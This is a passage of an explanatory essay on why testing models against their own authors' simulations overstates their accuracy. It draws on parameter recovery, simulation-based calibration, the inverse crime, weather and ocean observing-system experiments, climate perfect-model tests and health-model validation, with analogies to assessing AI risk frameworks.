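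Parameter recovery can reveal that an experiment contains too little information, that the code has errors, or that the data cannot separate certain pairs of parameters. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the process that produces real behaviour is probably much more complex than any model. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which covers models of brain recordings and behaviour together, recommends recovery tests to show that results are self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality.

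The invented team's earlier recovery test could not have revealed a wrong formula, because every fake log came from the team's own formula. Suppose again that only an agent's access to valuable systems matters, so that a task fails with probability 0.02 + 0.15 × access. If the team fits its line to logs from 200 such agents, it will estimate an effect of about 0.15, give or take 0.04. The estimate looks precise and clearly differs from zero, although the formula is wrong.

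### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian statisticians usually want a range of plausible values rather than a single estimate. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before they see the data, then use the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The exact calculation is often impossible, so a program approximates the posterior with a sample of random draws.

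Testing such a program on one known value can mislead, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) show in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. In their example, the true value is 0, the prior and the measurement error both have a variance of 1, and the measurement happens to be 2.1. A correct program gives a posterior centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.71 (they give 0.5), so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. A faulty program that uses variances of 10 gives the same centre with a standard deviation of 2.2, so it seems to have done better because the true value is only half a standard deviation away.

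Their solution, simulation-based calibration, repeats the test over the whole prior:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the program on the data and take, say, nine draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the program is correct, the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution for any given data set, so every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely and the plot is flat. If the program's posteriors are too wide, the true value falls in the middle too often and the plot has a hump. If they are too narrow, the plot is U-shaped, and if they are consistently too low or too high, it is lopsided. "Calibration" here means that the program's probabilities match how often things happen, not that a model has been tuned to data.

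In its usual form, the check will pass a program that ignores the data and returns the prior. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is well calibrated in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as how probable the data are under each draw. They show that, with suitable quantities, the check can in principle detect any error in the posterior.

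Opposite errors in different parts of the prior can also cancel out. *Posterior SBC* (2025) therefore focuses the check on values that are plausible given the real observations. A program that passes may still give very uncertain estimates. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, reports flat plots from 999 simulations, although the data could barely separate the effects of two parameters.

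None of these refinements tests the model against the world. Talts and colleagues say that the check covers only the computation, and Modrák and colleagues say that it cannot reveal a discrepancy between the model's assumptions and the process behind the real data. The check is a form of verification by the definitions used so far. Finding such a discrepancy requires real observations. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests running the simulator with many parameter values from the prior to see whether its output covers the observed data. If it doesn't, the guide warns against expecting the inference method to return the closest fit or a very uncertain answer.

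### The inverse crime

In many fields, researchers work backwards from measurements to their hidden cause, for example from echoes to the shape of an object. They need a forward model, which predicts the measurements a given cause would produce. They then look for a cause whose predicted measurements match the observed ones. Researchers commit the "inverse crime" if they use the same forward model to generate their test data and to work backwards from it. Weather forecasters call a similar arrangement an identical-twin experiment.

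Colton and Kress coined the term in a 1992 textbook on the scattering of waves. They warned that test data should come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver". The crime is easy to commit because an inversion program usually contains a forward model already. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* reviews a technique that forms images of a body's interior from electrical measurements at its surface. It calls using this built-in model a natural first test. The problem arises when researchers keep using the built-in model in later tests meant to show how well the method performs.

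Suppose a hidden quantity p lies between 0 and 1, and a real instrument gives a reading of p + 0.5p². A researcher's model leaves out the second term, so her method takes the reading as its estimate of p. If she tests the method on data generated from her own model, a p of 0.4 produces a reading of 0.4, and the method correctly returns 0.4. The error is zero for every value of p, however many she tests. The real instrument would read 0.48 when p is 0.4, so her estimate would be 20 per cent too high. When p is 0.8, her estimate would be 1.12, which is 40 per cent too high and outside the possible range.

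This example is a special case of an equation in *The inverse crime* (2004), where Wirgin asks what "no connection" could mean. He represents the difference between two models by the number of terms in their equations, and shows that the error tends to grow with the difference. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should ignore Colton and Kress's advice. But the test is meant to measure the error the method will make in practice, and a low error on test data is useful only if it predicts that. The 20 per cent figure is misleading unless the real instrument has the extra term. A useful test model therefore has to differ from the inversion in the ways that reality probably does.

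Wirgin is more persuasive when he argues that the inverse crime can be useful. His example is locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even when the same model is used to generate the data and to interpret it, the inversion finds infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. The researcher learns before collecting any real data that one measurement is not enough, and that a second at another frequency can help rule out the false positions. A method that fails under the most favourable conditions will probably also fail under worse ones.

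Researchers separate the two models to very different degrees. The electrical imaging review advises using an independent forward model, or at least a much finer grid that does not simply subdivide the original one. *AdjointFlow* (2026) tests a machine-learning method on data from less precise numerical solvers than the one that generated its training data. The method's accuracy barely changed, except on one type of test image with the least precise solver. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one solver's rounding and approximation errors, but the solvers all model the same underlying physics.

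*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on reconstructing asteroids' shapes, recommends that test data also differ in their noise, in how the surface scatters light and in how the model represents the surface. Even then, it says, simulations are likely to make the method look better than it is, because "nature is much more imaginative" than modellers are.

*ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026), which describes software for fitting models, tests the software on a model of blood clotting with ten unknown parameters. One experiment introduced a deliberate mismatch by changing six other reaction rates by 30 per cent before generating the data, so that no choice of the ten parameters could reproduce the data perfectly. The fitted model still followed the data, but its parameters were further from the true values than when the model was correct. It overestimated the delay before clotting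 by 5 to 9 per cent, while its previously biased estimate of the total amount of the clotting enzyme thrombin became accurate to within 2.5 per cent. A good fit, or even an accurate prediction, therefore didn't show that the model's parameters were right.

If a colleague rewrote the simulator used to test a risk framework in another programming language but kept the same rule for failures, the new version would not be independent in Colton and Kress's sense.

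### How much overlap inflated one result

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured how far a shared list of words can inflate a test result. Researchers may train models on the main collection of Korean dialect conversations but may not redistribute it, so Han asked how well synthetic data could replace it. A program produced these data by swapping standard Korean words and endings for regional ones, called markers. Han trained a language model on the result and measured its recovery:

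recovery = (synthetic-trained score − base score) / (real-trained score − base score)

The base score is the same model's score before any dialect training. A recovery of 100 per cent means synthetic data worked as well as real data.

One score measured the share of the model's output made up of dialect markers. For the best synthetic model, recovery was 92.3 per cent on this score and 119.3 per cent on a related score for matching the requested region, where synthetic data had apparently outperformed real data. Han then found that the program could generate every marker on the scoring list. When Han compared the model's sentences with human dialect sentences instead, recovery was 72.4 per cent.

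To test whether the shared list was responsible, Han withheld 20 per cent of the markers from the program, generated new training data and scored models only on the withheld markers. Recovery was 91.8 per cent for the model trained on data generated with those markers and 8.1 per cent for the model trained on data generated without them. Both training sets contained 8,600 examples. Scores for understanding dialect, identifying the region and resembling human sentences, which do not use the list, rose by 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points, no more than the difference between two training runs of the same kind.

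The low figure reflects a real weakness, since the model learned few dialect words beyond those the program supplied. The high figure accurately measured marker use but not dialect ability in general, because that ability did not noticeably change when the score collapsed.

The main comparison used one training run per condition, and the two training sets shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences. A separate sample of 8,758 examples gave a recovery of 8.4 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the 84-point fall. Han did not ask human speakers to judge the output.

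Han also proposed a statistic for this kind of overlap, called metric–construction coverage (MCC). It is the share of the markers on the scoring list that the program can generate. The original list had an MCC of 1. Han drew up new lists with lower coverage, 200 at each level and all of the same length, and used them to rescore sentences that the best synthetic model had already written.

| Coverage (MCC) | Median recovery | Middle 95 per cent of lists |
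|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.50 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 1 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

The model and its sentences were the same in every row. A negative recovery means the trained model used the listed words less than the base model did. The estimates at low coverage are imprecise because calculating recovery means dividing by the gap between the real-trained and base models, which was only a third as large at zero coverage as at full coverage. Neighbouring rows overlap, but the first and last do not.

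Researchers testing a risk framework could easily report a similar statistic, the share of the test's causes of failure that came from the framework's own list. For the loss-of-control scenarios, that share is 100 per cent.

### Testing on data from one generator

The same problem can arise when a machine-learning program generates the synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained data generators on real data sets, including medical records. They then trained a prediction model on one generator's output and tested it on more output from the same generator. Averaged over five data sets, the model scored 0.841 on the synthetic test and 0.738 on real data, where 1 would be perfect. A generator that has learned accidental patterns in its training data reproduces them in both the data used to train the prediction model and the data used to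 test it, so the model scores higher on the synthetic test by relying on them.

The synthetic test greatly overstated performance on three of the data sets, was accurate on one and understated performance on Covid-19 records, giving 0.832 where real data gave 0.912. It also distorted comparisons between methods. On prostate cancer records, simple logistic regression ranked first of seven methods on real data but fourth in the synthetic test, behind more complex methods.

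When van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators and tested each prediction model on data from the other generators, the average fell to between 0.71 and 0.72, slightly below the true figure. The ranking of the seven methods matched the real one. All the generators learned from the same real data, so this approach cannot correct errors they share.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, constructed a worst case. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then deliberately trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was as low as 0.5 per cent on synthetic images and as high as 99.25 per cent on real ones, a failure that testing only on synthetic images would not have revealed. Such a classifier would almost certainly never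 arise by accident. Among 90 models trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that synthetic data can help estimate a model's real error rate when labelled data are scarce, although how well this works depends heavily on the quality of the generator. These results offer only limited support for testing on a simulator of AI accidents. The image generators behind them learned from large numbers of real pictures, whereas a simulator based on its authors' assumptions may contain no information from real accidents.

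### Separating methods from their tests

In statistics, too, the people who invent a method usually design the simulations that test it. Bradley Efron remarked that it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples", or by putting less effort into the older method. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026) quote him in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* and list other ways to bias a comparison. Authors may know their own method better than the competing ones, drop unfavorable conditions or report only some of the results. None of this requires dishonesty, since journals expect a new method to outperform the old ones.

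One remedy is a neutral comparison, in which researchers compare existing methods without introducing one of their own. Bartoš and colleagues propose making such comparisons permanent through a living synthetic benchmark, a public collection of published methods and simulated scenarios. Anyone who adds a method or a scenario runs the new combinations of method and scenario and adds the results to the collection. Authors then no longer need to invent a test for their own method.

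One prototype tests methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings more often than negative ones. It uses four sets of scenarios from earlier studies. One recent method, p-uniform*, performed consistently well in two of the sets and erratically in the other two. A study using only the first two would have missed the erratic results. In the tests, almost every method was nearly as likely to produce a statistically significant result when there was no real effect as when there was one, so the likelihood ratio of such a result is not far above 1.

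The only exception was RoBMA, a method Bartoš co-authored. He discloses this and points out that other researchers developed all the scenarios. That makes the result more credible than a win in his own simulation, although he helped choose which studies the benchmark includes.

Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions of any synthetic benchmark "remain conditional on the chosen scenarios". Researchers can also tune a method to do well on a public benchmark's average score, so the test may become less independent of the method over time.

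Real data can make the scenarios more realistic. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) discusses setting a simulator's unknown values by fitting it to real data sets. But the modeller still chooses the form of the equations, for instance by assuming that the effects found in different studies follow a normal distribution. If that form is badly wrong, the fitted values can be meaningless.

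## Simulated truth in weather and climate science

Weather forecasters have tested their methods in simulated atmospheres since the 1950s. They also have a constant supply of real observations, so they have been able to find out when these simulations misled them and change how they run the tests.

### Observing system simulation experiments

A space agency may want to know whether a proposed satellite would improve weather forecasts before paying to build it. No data from the satellite exist yet, so researchers estimate its value with an observing system simulation experiment (OSSE).

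Every forecast needs a starting point. Forecasters get one through data assimilation, a procedure that combines the latest observations with the previous forecast and weights each by its estimated error. They call the result an analysis. In an OSSE, a simulation takes the place of the atmosphere. Atlas, in *Observing System Forecast Experiments at the DAO*, describes the method as NASA used it:

1. Run a detailed atmospheric model for a long period. This "nature run" stands in for the real weather.
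2. Sample the nature run where and when existing instruments would take measurements, and add errors to make synthetic observations. Do the same for the proposed instrument.
3. Assimilate the synthetic observations from the existing instruments into a forecasting model, as a control.
4. Repeat the assimilation with the proposed instrument's observations included.
5. Start forecasts from both analyses every few days and compare them with the nature run.

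If the forecasts that use the new instrument are closer to the nature run than the control forecasts are, the instrument has helped in the simulated world.

For existing instruments, researchers can run the real-data counterpart, an observing system experiment, in which they withhold or add actual observations and see how the forecasts change. Healy, Bormann and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) call this the "gold standard" in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components* (2024).

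Even a test on real data can be partly circular, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. In one ECMWF example, researchers removed all conventional (non-satellite) observations. The error in 12-hour wind forecasts seemed to rise by 40 per cent when they used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, but by only 10 per cent when they used weather-balloon readings. The operational analysis draws on the same observations as the control forecasts and so shares some of their errors, which makes the control look better than it is.

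### The identical-twin problem

In the earliest simulation studies, researchers used one model for both the truth and the forecasts. They ran it once to create an artificial history of the weather, then added random errors to its temperatures, winds and pressures to make simulated observations. They then ran the model again, inserting those observations where instruments would have supplied them. Several teams did this around 1970 to prepare for the Global Weather Experiment, an international observing programme. They concluded that satellite temperature profiles of the planned quality would substantially improve forecasts.

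According to Atlas, later tests with real satellite data exposed the limitations of these studies. He thinks their most important weakness was using one model for two purposes, which is known as the identical-twin problem. Like the inverse crime, it can lead to "overly optimistic results".

A forecast can go wrong because it starts from the wrong state or because the model gets wrong how that state changes. An identical twin experiment includes only the first kind of error. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a day, reaching 161 after five days, but forecasters without the new instrument think it starts at 90. If their model also uses 10 per cent growth, they forecast 145, and a perfect measurement of the starting value would remove the whole error of 16. If their model wrongly uses 5 per cent growth, they forecast 115, and the same measurement would cut the error only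 from 46 to 33, a reduction of 28 per cent. A test with the first model would greatly exaggerate how much the instrument would help forecasters who use the second.

NASA redesigned its experiments in the 1980s. Researchers now use a different model for the nature run than for the forecasts, usually a more accurate and detailed one. Ideally, the two models differ about as much as a state-of-the-art model differs from the real atmosphere.

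Researchers also try to make the errors in the synthetic observations realistic. Random noise is not enough, because real instruments have biases, and their errors may depend on the weather or resemble those of neighbouring measurements. Errors also arise because an instrument and a model's grid cell cover different volumes of air, and because the formulas that convert a model's variables into what an instrument would detect are imperfect. In *Some General and Fundamental Requirements for Designing Observing System Simulation Experiments (OSSEs)*, Errico and Privé list a common shortcut that ignores such differences, which is to treat satellite measurements of radiation as if a weather balloon had taken them.

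Finally, researchers check the set-up by repeating a real-data experiment inside the simulation. If withholding an existing satellite's data harms the simulated forecasts about as much as the real ones, they can accept the results for a proposed instrument without adjustment. If not, they can try to correct them. For example, if an existing instrument seems twice as useful in the simulation as in reality, they can halve the estimated benefit of the new one. This correction assumes that the simulation exaggerates the value of both instruments by the same factor.

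### The NOAA checklist

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes a standard for these experiments, Hoffman and Atlas's *The OSSE checklist*. It consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation and a warning about what may follow from the wrong answer. It is meant for both the people who run the experiments and those who use the results.

To make the nature run a credible substitute for the real weather, Hoffman and Atlas recommend that it cover at least a year and come from a model that forecasters have vetted in daily use. They also suggest collecting a statistic of interest from recent real years, replacing one of those years at random with the simulated one, and checking whether it stands out. If every simulated cyclone avoided North America, for instance, the nature run would fail. It need not match reality in every respect, but the results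 may be unreliable if it "cannot pass as a random draw from reality". Researchers should document its known faults and draw no conclusions that depend on them.

The checklist also covers whether the nature run (the simulated truth) differs enough from the forecasting model, and whether researchers used different formulas to create the synthetic observations and to interpret them. Too much similarity can make a new instrument look either more or less useful than it is. It can look less useful if a few observations are enough to bring the forecasting model close to the simulated truth, because that leaves little for another instrument to improve.

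The strongest warning, marked "DANGER", is against using a reanalysis as the nature run. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by assimilating real observations into a model. In regions without observations, it is mostly the model's own short-term forecast. Simulated measurements from those regions would therefore differ little from what a similar model already predicted, and a satellite designed to fill the gaps would seem nearly worthless.

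In the 2023 conference slides *Leveraging Observing System Simulation Experiments for Satellite Instrument Design*, Moradi, Prive and colleagues complain that many researchers run these experiments without enough attention to detail. They add that instrument teams typically keep experimenting "until they achieve the specific results they seek", which weakens the evidence in the same way as revising a simulator until a risk framework passes.

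Privé (2023), in *OSSEs*, advises against running a simulation experiment when researchers cannot model the phenomenon, simulate the new observations or assimilate them. She also warns that the results apply only within the simulated system unless researchers validate its behaviour against the real world. Much of this work remains unfinished even in meteorology. Hu et al. (2025), in *On methods for assessment of the value of observations*, list generating and validating nature runs among the research still needed for forecasts detailed enough to represent individual storms.

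### Two kinds of twin in the Gulf of Mexico

Oceanographers continued to use identical twin experiments long after meteorologists recognised the problem. *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) made the first direct comparison of the two approaches for the ocean. The researchers chose the Gulf of Mexico, where forecasters had urgently needed to predict currents after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

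All the forecasts used an ocean model called ROMS. In the non-identical experiment, the simulated truth came from another model, HYCOM. In the identical experiment, it also came from ROMS, but with a different starting state, different winds and different conditions at the edges of the Gulf.

From each truth, Yu and colleagues drew three sets of synthetic observations. The first contained only satellite measurements of sea surface height and temperature. The second added profiles (measurements taken at a series of depths) at the places and dates of a real survey. That survey had 472 temperature profiles, most no deeper than 400 metres, and only 34 salinity profiles. The third replaced the survey-based profiles with temperature and salinity profiles down to 1,000 metres across the whole central Gulf.

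They assimilated the observations from April to early September 2010, mostly at weekly intervals, and continued the forecasts for another four weeks. They then calculated how much closer the model came to the truth than a run without observations. The table gives the percentage reduction in average error for the first and third sets.

| Quantity | Different models: satellites only | Different models: with full profiles | Same model: satellites only | Same model: with full profiles |
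|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea surface height | 51 | 51 | 59 | 57 |
| Temperature | 29 | 33 | 45 | 50 |
| Salinity | 11 | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| Currents | 25 | 26 | 46 | 46 |

The identical twin made satellite data look much more useful than the non-identical one did. In the identical twin, satellite data reduced the error by 45 per cent for temperature and 46 per cent for currents, compared with 29 and 25 per cent in the non-identical twin. But the identical twin made the profiles look less useful for salinity, where they added 6 percentage points to the reduction in error instead of 12.

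These errors changed the apparent relative value of the two kinds of observation. With different models, the profiles reduced the salinity error by about as much as the satellites did. With the same model, the satellites appeared to reduce it three and a half times as much as the profiles. An agency using the same-model result to divide its budget between them might have cut the wrong one. No single correction factor could fix this, because the identical twin experiment overvalued the satellites and undervalued the profiles.

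The size of this effect may depend partly on the profiles being added second. Healy and colleagues warn that when researchers add observations one kind at a time, each kind's apparent value depends on the order. Yu and colleagues say the identical twin undervalued temperature profiles too, but in the averages above the undervaluation is clear only for salinity. For temperature, the profiles added 4 points with different models and 5 with the same model.

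This happened because the simulated truth and the forecasts in the identical experiment shared the same physics and level of detail. Once satellite data had corrected the surface, the model largely corrected the deeper water by itself, so the profiles added little. Satellite data alone cut the error in August currents at a depth of 400 metres by about 67 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the non-identical experiment. They even seemed to improve the small-scale currents near the spill site, which the non-identical experiment did not reproduce well.

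A standard check did not reveal the problem. Oceanographers had proposed that errors in a twin experiment should grow about as fast as errors between a good model and the real ocean. For sea surface height, the real rate was 0.042 centimetres a day, compared with 0.048 in the non-identical experiment and 0.040 in the identical one. Both experiments passed, and the misleading identical one was slightly closer to the real rate. A second check distinguished them, because only the non-identical results closely resembled those from assimilating real observations. Any simulator validated on a single statistic could likewise pass the test and give misleading results.

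The non-identical experiment was not fully independent either, because HYCOM supplied the starting state and boundary conditions for the ROMS forecasts as well as the simulated truth. The HYCOM run had also assimilated real observations, contrary to the advice in the NOAA checklist for weather studies. A more independent truth might have produced a larger difference between the two experiments.

People who design AI risk frameworks could misjudge their options in a similar way. Suppose the invented team's simulator always gave highly autonomous agents weak oversight. The team might conclude that it could rate autonomy alone and skip inspecting how companies supervise their agents. If oversight varies independently of autonomy among real agents, the team would have dropped a rating it needed. Circularity can therefore mislead even people who only want to compare options and don't care about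 the absolute scores.

### Checking simulations against real instruments

Even when a different model simulates the truth, it may still be too similar to the forecasting model. Privé, McGrath-Spangler and colleagues (2023) say in *Robustness of Observing System Simulation Experiments* that simulated forecasts still tend to contain less model error than real ones. If the simulated truth in the earlier example grew by 10 per cent a day and the forecasting model assumed 9 per cent, a perfect starting measurement would remove 68 per cent of the error, compared with 28 per cent for the real forecasting system.

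Privé and colleagues compared an older version of NASA's simulation system with a newer one that had more model error. They checked how closely the newer version matched the real forecasting system, including its forecast errors and the effect of each kind of observation. They also tested three proposed sources of data in both versions to see whether their conclusions depended on the amount of model error. AI researchers could do the same with little extra work by varying how far the simulator departs from the framework's assumptions and reporting which conclusions stay the same.

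ECMWF has compared simulated and real data from COSMIC-2, a group of satellites that measure how the atmosphere bends navigation signals. Healy and colleagues describe how researchers simulated the satellites' measurements at the times and places of the real ones, then fed each set into an ensemble, a group of parallel assimilations with slightly different inputs. The spread among the members is an estimate of uncertainty, and useful observations should reduce it.

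Real and simulated data reduced the spread of 12-hour temperature forecasts by very similar amounts, with small differences in the tropics. This is good evidence that the simulation can predict how a new instrument of this type will affect the ensemble. But the simulated data came from ECMWF's own analyses, so they could not add information about the real atmosphere. Healy and colleagues point out that equal reductions in spread do not always improve forecasts equally.

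Real data can also expose a false alarm. In an OSSE published in 2022, adding more measurements of this type made simulated winds in the tropical stratosphere worse. Experiments with real measurements did not show this problem, so Healy and colleagues advise ignoring the result. They add that such a fault would be much harder to notice for a completely new type of instrument, and recommend using several methods. A simulator of AI failures has the same disadvantage, because people most need it for unprecedented failures, where there are no real cases to check it against.

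The European satellite Aeolus provided a more complete test of a prediction. A 2007 ensemble study, published before launch, suggested that the satellite's laser measurements of wind would be valuable. The instrument's errors were larger than expected, but ECMWF found that its data still improved forecasts. Healy and colleagues consider the early study reasonably consistent with this outcome. They also note that some percentage gains predicted by another early study, of satellites similar to COSMIC-2, are no longer achievable because the rest of the observing network has improved. A simulated result can therefore go out of date even if it was initially accurate, and AI systems change faster than weather satellites.

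### Climate projections with withheld futures

Climate scientists can test a prediction method without waiting until the middle of the century by running a perfect-model test, which treats one model's simulation as the real climate. They apply the method to data from only the simulated past, then compare its prediction with the simulated future. The test is too easy if the method was built from models very similar to the one that produced the simulation.

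O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, tested five methods that use past observations to adjust climate projections. Some give more weight to models that reproduce the past well, and others scale a projection up or down to match past trends. The test was harder because all five methods relied on an older generation of climate models, while the simulated truths came from a newer generation that represents some processes better.

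The organisers took 125 simulations from the newer models, removed information that would identify them and released only the data for 1860 to 2014. Five research groups then predicted how temperature and precipitation in three parts of Europe would change between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060. The organisers revealed the simulated futures only after receiving every prediction.

The methods generally improved predictions of summer temperature, though one based on many runs of a single climate model did badly in the Mediterranean. Improvements for winter temperature were smaller and less consistent. None of the methods substantially improved predictions of precipitation, and several made predictions of winter precipitation worse. In northern Europe, even a combination of all five did worse on winter precipitation than the unadjusted projections.

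This failure makes the successes more credible because it shows that the methods could fail the test. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that they failed because the effect of climate change on European precipitation is small compared with natural variation, and because none of the methods directly uses changes in large-scale winds, which strongly influence rain and snow. Anyone who had tested the methods only on temperature might have trusted them for precipitation too.

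The newer models also showed that the methods were overconfident. Their 98 per cent ranges missed the true temperature change far more often than 2 per cent of the time. Combining the five methods largely solved this, because their differences widened the range. The combination also had the best average rank for temperature in both seasons, though some individual methods beat it in particular regions.

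Most of the overconfidence came from the 87 simulations whose models were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the older generation. The other 38 were within the older range. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, substantial overconfidence could hardly occur in a simpler test that holds back one member of the older generation at a time. Such a test would therefore have hidden one of the methods' main weaknesses.

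The two generations are still related. Several of the newer models are direct successors of older ones, and some models produced more than one of the 125 simulations, so these amount to fewer than 125 independent tests. Models of both generations may also share errors. O'Reilly and colleagues note that almost all current simulations fail to reproduce the recent lack of warming in the eastern Pacific, and that this lack of warming may be temporarily holding back processes that would strengthen future warming. If so, a method could predict all 125 simulated futures well and still be wrong about the real one. Adding simulations with the same fault would not reduce that risk, just as more runs cannot make up for a simulator's low relevance.

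With those reservations, the results gave O'Reilly and colleagues some justification for applying the methods to real observations of European summer temperature. The combined median projection was just under 2°C of warming in northern Europe and just over 2°C in central Europe and the Mediterranean. The adjustments were fairly modest, because the real observations agreed with the older models better than many of the simulated observations had.

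### When agreement between models is evidence

Climate scientists often become more confident in a result when many models agree on it. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that relied on some version of this idea. They objected that agreement means little unless the models are independent, and that the field had no systematic way to assess whether they were.

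Lloyd defends a version of the argument that does not depend on agreement alone. She starts with the variety of things a model gets right. Climate models that simulate one variable accurately often do poorly on another, so success with both is stronger evidence for a model than success with one.

Lloyd's best examples are results that modellers did not tune for, because critics can object that modellers tune their models to reproduce twentieth-century warming, so citing that match as evidence counts the same data twice. Models matched the observed change in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the two lowest layers of the atmosphere, although nobody had used that information to develop them. They also reproduced the pattern of warming near the surface and cooling high above it, which is what greenhouse gases should cause.

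Successful climate models vary in their assumptions about clouds, aerosols and other processes, but in all of them greenhouse gases cause a significant part of late twentieth-century warming. Lloyd argues that when many varied models fit the observations and share one causal mechanism, their success supports that mechanism. Measurements of individual parts of a model provide further support. For example, researchers can measure in a laboratory how gases absorb radiation, and use field observations to develop and check the formulas for clouds.

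Jeffrey Kiehl's study of 11 models complicates this argument. The models' estimates of the effect of aerosols differed by up to a factor of three, and their sensitivity to changes in the atmosphere by a factor of two, but all simulated twentieth-century warming well. A model that is too sensitive can still match the record if it also has too much cooling from aerosols, the kind of cancelling error Oreskes and colleagues warned about. Kiehl thought the differences would matter less in future as greenhouse gases came to dominate, and Lloyd concludes that the models' common treatment of greenhouse gases remains well supported. Lloyd's conclusion is reasonable for the claim that these gases cause warming, but the models provide weaker support for any precise estimate of how much.

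Parker asks whether agreement by itself makes a prediction about the future more credible. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), she considers several ways it might:

- **Truth:** agreement would show that a prediction is likely to be true if scientists had good reason to think that at least one of the models was adequate for judging it. If all the models agree, the adequate one must agree too.
- **Confidence:** agreement would justify a significant increase in confidence if the models were much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one.
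- **Security:** agreement might make a claim to have evidence more secure, because the claim would be less likely to collapse if one model's assumptions proved wrong.

One argument for greater confidence uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns the reliability of majority votes. If 11 models are each right with probability 0.7 and make their errors independently, the majority will be right with probability 0.92. If the 11 models are effectively copies of one another, that probability remains 0.7.

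Scientists could meet the first of Parker's conditions by defining a range of models that probably includes an adequate one, then testing the whole range or looking for the models whose predictions differ most. In practice, they mostly use models that research centres have already built, and many of these share code and assumptions. Parker concludes that none of the arguments she considers works for interesting predictions from current climate models, and calls the findings "disappointing". The philosopher Corey Dethier describes her conclusion as the apparent consensus among people who write about the question.

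Parker and Lloyd disagree less than they seem to. Parker's conclusion is about predictions supported only by agreement among models. Lloyd's argument also requires each model to fit real observations and its parts to have independent support. Someone can accept, on the evidence Lloyd describes, that greenhouse gases cause warming and still doubt a regional forecast on which twenty related models agree.

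If several laboratories built simulators of AI accidents on similar assumptions, and all the simulators showed that weak oversight leads to more failures, their agreement would be little evidence for that claim. On Lloyd's argument, the agreement would start to count as evidence if one simulator matched incident rates at a company and another matched how long operators took to notice faults.

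## Blind tests and real outcomes in epidemiology

Epidemic modellers face the same difficulty as people who model AI risk. A new disease may have no close precedent, and no government would let it spread unchecked to test a forecast. Epidemiologists have still run two kinds of test more demanding than a trial in the modeller's own simulator. In one, somebody else writes the simulator and hides its settings. In the other, forecasters submit predictions and wait for the real numbers of cases and deaths.

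### Five kinds of validation

*Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy et al., 2012), guidance written for a joint task force of two professional societies, distinguishes five types of validation for health models. A test in a simulator that the model's own authors built can fully satisfy only one of them.

| Type | What evaluators do | Can the authors' own simulator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Ask experts to judge the structure, data sources, assumptions and results | Only in part, by giving experts results to judge |
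| Verification (internal validity) | Check that the code is accurate | Yes |
| Cross-validation | Compare the results with those of other models of the same problem | Only in form, if the same people wrote both models |
| External validation | Compare the results with real-world results | No |
| Predictive validation | Compare the results with events observed afterwards | No |

Eddy and colleagues consider the last two the strongest. They also count verification as a type of validation, so a health modeller who has only checked the code can truthfully say they have validated the model. The invented team could say the same, but it could not claim cross-validation, because a simulator whose failure rule contains the team's own score is not a second model.

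Many health modellers do not use the strongest types of validation. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally*, a systematic review, found that 16 per cent of studies reported only internal validation, 5 per cent only external validation and 11 per cent both. About two-thirds reported neither, although 97 per cent had varied their assumptions in a sensitivity analysis. In another review, *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, every study had assessed face and internal validity, and 53 per cent had attempted external validation. That review defines cross-validity as consistency across samples or populations within one study, so readers cannot infer from the term alone that a model was compared with an independent one.

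### The RAPIDD Ebola challenge

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015 caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. Many groups forecast its course, but at different times, from different data and for different areas, so nobody could fairly compare their accuracy. RAPIDD, a US government research programme, therefore organised a contest on synthetic epidemics, which Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*.

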